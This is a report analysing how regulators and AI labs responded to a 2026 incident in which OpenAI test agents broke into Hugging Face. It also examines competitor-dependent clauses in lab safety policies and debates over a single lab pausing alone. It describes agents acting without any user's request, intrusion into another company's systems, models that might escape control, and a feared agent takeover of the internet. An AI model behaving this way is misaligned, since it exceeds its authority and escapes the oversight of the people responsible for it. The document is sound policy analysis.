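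The new state laws probably didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The other two states copied California's definition. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California official told legislators in August that the break-in hadn't met the threshold.

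OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to toughen the law, partly by requiring companies to monitor models for such incidents during development. An executive Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought these rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford them.

### Which reactions came from the calls to slow down?

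On September 12, Amodei published an essay saying that the industry should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Much of what governments did that autumn was not a response to these calls, as the dates and wording show.

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Link to the break-in | Link to the September 12 calls |
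|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House bill to let the government shut down risky models | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure | None, seven weeks too early |
| September 8 | US Treasury Secretary says the US can't pause | Indirect at most | None, four days too early |
| September 9 | Senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Direct | None, three days too early |
| By September 14 | China criticizes "fearmongering" | No clear link | Direct |
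| September 18 | Newsom orders new safety recommendations | Asks how to cover such incidents | Possible |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Includes a promise about hacking | Possible, but no slowdown |

Congress was already reacting to the break-in during the summer. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill. Two days is little time to write a bill, so the break-in may explain the bill's timing better than its contents. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry was explicitly about the break-in, but he also cited recent warnings that AI might threaten human existence, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

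Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". His remark is particularly easy to misread as an answer to the lab chiefs, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted it before Amodei's essay came out. Bessent may have had in mind OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic researcher, who had recently warned about the pace of development. President Trump did reject a slowdown after the lab chiefs had called for one, also citing competition with China, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

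China's reaction is the easiest to trace to the calls to slow down. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". He seems to have been answering Amodei's remarks about China more than the idea of slowing down. His objection doesn't confirm Bessent's prediction, because nobody had offered China a joint pause. The two governments could have explored one, but by early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

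Newsom's order had several causes. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, mentions the break-ins, public alarm and the lab chiefs' calls. Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model, which would close the gap that the break-in had exposed. He also asked about a kill switch and outside evaluators. Amodei's promise, made just before the order, to give evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems could have influenced Newsom, but SB 1047 had included a kill switch and outside audits two years earlier.

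The agencies' recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI that designs its own successors. These measures are much closer to what the early supporters of safety frameworks had wanted, but they are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

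OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The break-in and similar incidents almost certainly prompted the second promise, and the calls might have prompted the first. But nothing in the accord is binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "press ahead". The White House was already relying on voluntary agreements before the lab chiefs spoke, since it had agreed a voluntary framework with the leading labs in early August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

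The calls may even have made some officials less willing to regulate. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks said, everyone would know they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A lab that slowed down first would have been harder to accuse of this.

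We can't fully separate the two causes, because the break-in helped bring about the calls. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists the break-in first among three reasons for the shift in public opinion behind the calls. China's criticism may therefore have been an indirect effect of the break-in, even though China didn't mention it.

It is also unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had contained its test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One of those incidents might have caused the alarm instead, but if OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other two, Anthropic and Meta might have said nothing.

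### Direction and size

These cases often show which way users or regulators moved, but rarely how far a different choice would have moved them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20 found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll came after both the break-in and the calls, so by itself it can't show how much either changed people's minds. The study of age checks could estimate the size of the effect because it could compare states that passed the law with states that didn't. There is no similar comparison for what would have happened if OpenAI had contained its test.

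The same difficulty affects a claim some Californians now make about SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the break-in. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy on AI by about two years.

Wiener may well be right. The bill covered models that acted without a user's request, as these did. But it applied only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe or something comparably serious, and lawyers could have argued about that just as they now argue about SB 53. A duty to report in July would also have added little, since OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. It could have mattered more in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity by its agents. If the company had been required to tell the state then, somebody might have made it secure the test before the agents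 reached Hugging Face.

The figure of two years is harder to support. It is roughly the time between the veto and Newsom's new order, so a critic who uses it seems to assume that events would have followed the same course, only earlier. But companies would have had two more years to challenge the law in court, and opponents in Congress, who tried in 2025 to block state AI laws altogether, would have had a stricter law to point to. A critic can reasonably say that signing SB 1047 would have brought outside audits to California sooner, but saying how much sooner requires estimating whether the law would have survived.

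## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Laws such as SB 53 make large developers publish a safety framework, but the developers decide most of what goes into it. Several have included a rule that lets them relax or skip a safeguard if a competitor goes without it. The rule rests on the counterfactual claim that keeping the safeguard would have done little good while the competitor lacked it.

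Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and required higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes the one exception, an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help to do so. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

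Later versions gave rivals' conduct a much larger role.

| Version | In force | When rivals' conduct matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | From September 2023 | In an extreme emergency | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | From October 2024 | When another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
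| 3.0 to 3.4 | From February 2026 | Whenever the stricter safeguards are at issue | Anthropic commits to them only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful too |

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones and promises to go further only under certain conditions. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under version 2, not knowing was a reason to keep the strict safeguards, but under version 3 it means Anthropic's promise to adopt them doesn't apply. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promises to maintain them whatever anyone else does.

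### If one developer paused

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, everyone could be in more danger. The developers with the weakest safeguards "would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research or benefit the public.

The antecedent of this counterfactual already includes the rivals' response, as in the earlier example of a lab that delays while its rival rushes. Anthropic needs the further premise that others would carry on before it can conclude anything about what a pause would do, and it offers no evidence about any particular competitor. It concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

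Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, now works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further than the policy by saying that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. He may well know more than outsiders do, but they can't check a claim about unnamed companies. In the autumn, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among the labs to pace development. So at least one rival was interested in a joint slowdown by then, though this doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had stopped alone in February.

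The next premise is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That would happen immediately only if they were also the fastest. If Anthropic had stopped, the lead would probably have passed to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute graded both just behind Anthropic on safety in 2025. Competition from careless labs might later have lowered OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's standards, but that is a separate claim that also needs evidence.

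Whether a paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research depends on how long it paused. It could still study the models it had, but over a year or two, investors might leave, and so might researchers who wanted to work on the newest systems. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long it could last, but it evidently thinks it could survive some delay, because it promises to delay under certain conditions.

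Anthropic (2026) gives more evidence for the premise that governments wouldn't respond to a pause by restraining everyone else. Its announcement of version 3 said that its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial hadn't clearly shown that the risk was high. Meanwhile, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thinks that a pause in such a "grey zone" would mostly look like a false alarm.

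That was a reasonable reading of American politics in February 2026. Anthropic repeated the argument almost word for word in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, eight days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Officials were much more interested in AI safety that autumn, at least in California, so the premise about governments was less secure.

Anthropic doesn't need every premise to be true, though. An unconditional promise to pause applies both when pausing would help and when it would backfire, so a realistic chance of backfiring is a reason not to make one. Anthropic can also still pause voluntarily, as it made clear when it issued version 3.1 in April (Anthropic, 2026). But this reasoning supports a promise with well-chosen exceptions at least as strongly as it supports having no promise.

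### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

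| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
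| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard significantly improves on its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead. The second doesn't apply either, because it applies only if *all* such competitors are careful. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, even if the other rival is careful. Anthropic's argument was about cases like this, but it also has no duty to delay if both rivals are careful but it can't tell that they are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it would strongly consider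 pausing in other cases too.

The policy places some checks on how Anthropic may use the comparison. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must explain in a published Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

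### OpenAI's clause and the others

OpenAI added its version of the rule in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which open a new route. If another developer releases a system with either kind of capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may adjust only if it

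- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- says publicly that it is making the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. Now it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

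The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's version 2, because it stops OpenAI from lowering its standards to its rival's level. But OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they make the ordinary judgment of whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches the three conditions to adjustments but doesn't explicitly attach them to this judgment, so a careless rival could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything publicly.

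OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. A competitor without such monitoring would avoid that overhead, so OpenAI could be tempted to use its clause. The existing framework still applied on September 1, when OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

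Williams and Dreksler's team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it may still accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weak security. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to what is already available.

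Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Taken literally, this test could clear two equally dangerous models from different companies, because neither would be the only one that could enable it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

### What a lab would have to establish

Before lowering a safeguard on these grounds, a lab has to show that its rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguard wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that labs would struggle to show any of this.

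Labs have trouble measuring even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, it still hadn't determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a lab may have to rely on published test results, which the rival can exaggerate or obtain by methods that aren't comparable.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. A lab that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will lower its own safeguards without good reason. Lowering them saves money, so the lab has little incentive to catch either mistake.

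Even if the lab has perfect information about its rival, the total risk might rise. For misuse, the lab is assuming that anyone it turns away would immediately get the same help from the rival. That requires criminals to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. Some will know only the more famous model, or lack the skill to run an open-weight one. The assumption also requires that having both models is no more useful than having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely because two models may have complementary strengths.

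Replacement is an even worse assumption for accidents. A model that gives dangerous health advice endangers its users, many of whom would never have used the rival's model. Each additional model that might escape human control also adds risk. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Escaped models might also help each other.

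Comparing a product's safety with that of its competitors can be reasonable. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, which keeps standards from falling. The labs' clauses use a similar comparison to permit lower standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

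### How small increases add up

Suppose three labs each cause 10 serious incidents a year. Each may relax its safeguards as long as this raises the industry's current total by no more than 10%, an increase they all consider too small to matter. They take turns, and each uses the full allowance.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A relaxes its safeguards | 13 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
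| B does the same | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 |
| C does the same | 13 | 13 | 14 | 40 |
| After a second round | 17 | 18 | 18 | 53 |

(The figures are rounded.) The total has risen by 77%, although no single decision raised it by more than 10%. Each lab's relaxation became part of the next lab's baseline. If the labs had all measured increases against the original 30, they would have had to stop at 33.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would prevent this if the labs judged each other correctly. In the table's first row, all the labs are equally careful, so none could relax its safeguards. But suppose two labs cause 10 incidents each, and each overestimates the other's by 25%. Each aims to stay 10% below what it thinks the other causes. The first lab thinks its rival causes 12.5 and allows itself 11.25. The rival then thinks the first lab causes about 14 and allows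 itself 12.7. After three turns each, they cause about 18 and 20, and each lab believed it was still the safer of the two every time it relaxed its safeguards.

Standards can also fall suddenly if one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage. A sudden fall is easy to see, but gradual increases may go unnoticed unless a regulator or another outside body tracks the total.

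### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky's main argument for version 3 is that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at higher capability thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down enough to have much the same effect.

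Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But strong pressure is most likely to affect subjective judgments. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its research thresholds, while admitting that such decisions had become more subjective than it would like.

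He also thinks that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy got many departments to work together on making models resist attempts to extract weapons advice, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. The more distant security goals didn't have this effect, because people couldn't see how to reach them. Version 3 replaces those goals with a public roadmap of nearer ones, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

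This is a better argument than the one about rivals because it depends on what Karnofsky saw inside the company, not on how others would have reacted. But version 3 may distort Anthropic's judgment in a new way. Anthropic now has to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are careful, so it has a reason to find that a rival is close behind or careless. Williams and Freund see a similar danger in keeping the old promise and using its escape clause, which would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small.

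Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't honor, and they value the new Risk Reports. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If so, version 3 would lead rivals to lower their safeguards, an effect Anthropic leaves out of its argument about pausing.

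### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they were later tempted to break it.

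Critics also point to financial interests. Habryka says the promise made it socially acceptable for employees to work at Anthropic, and that those who made the promise are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company. Such interests are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, even though they don't make an argument wrong, and the policy contains little such evidence about rivals.

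Hubinger replies that he said the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, and that METR, the nonprofit he worked with to develop the idea, suggested an escape clause in 2023. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The charge is strongest for people who relied on the 2023 version, which had a single narrow exception. Anyone who read the October 2024 version could have seen that a careless rival might release Anthropic from its safeguards, but only if the rival had passed the threshold or was about to. Under version 3, Anthropic may pass the threshold first without the stricter safeguards, unless it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful.

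Some of the critics still think Anthropic was right to abandon the policy. Habryka calls the old version "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, but says the company should still answer for breaking its word. These views are consistent, because Anthropic could have wronged people by adopting version 3 even if the world is safer under it. Breaking promises can also affect safety, because a lab that offers to pause if others do needs rivals to believe it, and they are less likely to accept the offer if the lab is known for dropping promises.

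Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use careless rivals as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it ever makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. This shows that Anthropic will give up some speed, but the delay is probably too short to prove either of them wrong.

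## Whether one lab should stop alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who fear that AI could kill everyone argued about whether a lab that shares this fear should stop building AI even if its rivals carry on. No frontier lab has done this, so both sides rely on predictions about how others would react. If a lab does stop, observers will see how others respond but not what would have happened if it had continued.

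### Alexander's fallback

The blogger Scott Alexander named the strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in an essay opposing it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a safety-minded company must stop regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. Safety-minded employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries would carry on. Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues anyway.

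He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he doubts it will happen, and he thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks Plan C into steps. The safety-minded labs race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the other labs catch up.

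Plan C needs safety-minded labs at the front of the race, and a lab that stops won't stay there. Alexander therefore predicts that if such labs stopped alone, the race would go on and Plan C would have little chance. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

But Plan C also depends on a prediction about rivals. Suppose two safety-minded labs are one month apart and six months ahead of everyone else. They have six months to work on alignment if they cooperate, but otherwise the leader has only one. Anthropic's lead might be even shorter. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects it to have a usable lead of less than a month when it matters.

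In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the labs might fail to agree. He could answer that a few labs with similar worries would agree more easily than the whole world would. Still, they would have to agree when the AI was most valuable and each lab had the most to gain by cheating. Buterin and Pace also object to his position on moral grounds.

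### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacks a weak version of stopping alone and admits as much deep in his essay. Irving's version works like this:

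1. A leading lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or small experiments aimed at capabilities as well.
2. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it fit what they do.
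3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab starts training again.

The last step answers much of Alexander's objection. If nobody follows, the lab has lost some of its lead but keeps its staff, computers and customers, and may have made progress on alignment.

Moving staff to products would help pay for the pause. Irving told Tom Reed, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that there is a "massive product overhang", meaning people have only begun to learn what existing models can do. He thinks people would keep finding better uses for these models even if training stopped for ten years. This is a better argument for a pause by every lab than for a pause by one. The economy can keep growing with today's models, but a lab that pauses alone can lose customers when a rival releases something better.

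Irving disagrees that getting a company to promise "we'll stop if you stop" must be easier than getting it to stop now. The promise wouldn't bind the company if its rivals refused, but Irving argues that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their intentions, which companies don't tend to do. For example, a rival that starts no large training run for three months might be joining the pause, but it might also be short of chips or between models. Anthropic has the same problem with its own policy, which commits it to some delays only if it can tell that it is clearly ahead or that its rivals are careful.

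The problem also affects the end of Irving's pause, because the lab has to decide whether anyone has followed. The lab could make this less ambiguous by announcing in advance a date and a test, such as outside evaluators confirming that a rival has stopped its frontier training. Without a test, a lab that wanted to resume could always say that nobody had really joined.

Anthropic said that the world needed a pause but that it couldn't pause alone because less cautious companies would carry on. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, objects that this ignores the other effects a pause might have. The objection is fair against anyone who predicts only how rivals would respond, but it doesn't show that the other effects would be large.

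### Small steps and resignations

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best and probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what it means for a single lab or person. He thinks Plan C could fail if every safety-minded lab stopped for good, but that one lab slowing down or a few researchers quitting might help it. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

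Irving makes the same distinction about staff. He told Reed that many safety researchers should leave the labs for governments, because the labs already have a lot of them and would partly make up for the loss. But he says it would probably be bad if all of them left at once. So a claim about the effect of people quitting needs to specify how many quit.

Mowshowitz also thinks that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously achieve something. The best evidence may be Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024. He risked his equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, and many politicians and journalists have read its scenarios.

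Both effects are real, but neither is a slowdown. Resignations can also move talent to a competitor or lead to a new one. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and criticized the company's safety culture. He then joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier.

Someone who doesn't want to resign alone could make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a work stoppage by researchers at several labs, starting with a survey of which conditional pledges they would publicly sign. Irving's worry about ambiguous evidence applies less here, because anyone can count signatures. But it would still be hard to tell whether everyone who signed had stopped work.

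### Would a pause waste the lead, or never end?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) He thinks companies can reduce the danger by paying for more monitoring and delaying whenever something looks risky, which they can do only if they have a lead and some market power. He says that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks.

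Decker thinks this would be a particularly bad time to stop, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, which looks silly in hindsight. But that decision is weak evidence that a pause now would also be unnecessary, and GPT-2 could not have broken into another company's systems. Irving told Reed in June that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years. If so, the three years Decker describes may be about as long as a lab has to decide whether to stop.

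Decker's other objection is that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, so a pause until then would last forever. He also argues that we can't prove that we understand one another, and have to be content with communication being "solved enough". A pause could likewise end once alignment is "solved enough". Irving's pause avoids the objection because it ends if nobody joins.

Others disagree about whether development would restart after everyone had stopped. Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long stop, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Both could be partly right, since investors might lose a great deal and stay away for several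 years but eventually return.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He says a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more, so another year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

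He argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how a group of agents can pursue a goal nobody intended. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

These are reasons for the whole industry to slow down, and most of Amodei's plan depends on others. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The table shows what Anthropic is doing alone.

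| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them access similar to an employee's | The same at every frontier company, by law |
| Using a new model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days after training, as an experiment | A legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Training | Delays its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Limits on the pace of progress, with government support |
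| China | | Talks between governments about safety, while export controls stay in place |

The delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had led to the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

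Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets a much smaller number in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period when AI is taking over that research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

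Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's sacrifice makes AI little safer by itself, and most of its value would have to come from others following.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan is much like Irving's conditional pause, but applies to countries instead of labs.

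So far, investors haven't punished Anthropic for going slower. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that its shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. But one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors view a slowdown, especially since the announcement also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Investors might react very differently to a full stop.

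Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei's way of influencing rivals helps overall. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that by racing to build superintelligence while setting an example, Anthropic encourages others both to race and to copy its safety practices. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which might lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters for hiring.

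### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's response

OpenAI's proposal relies even more on agreement. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold (OpenAI). According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

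A shared limit needs a shared measure. A week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports, Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Each lab could promise not to train a model below an agreed perplexity until the lab was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

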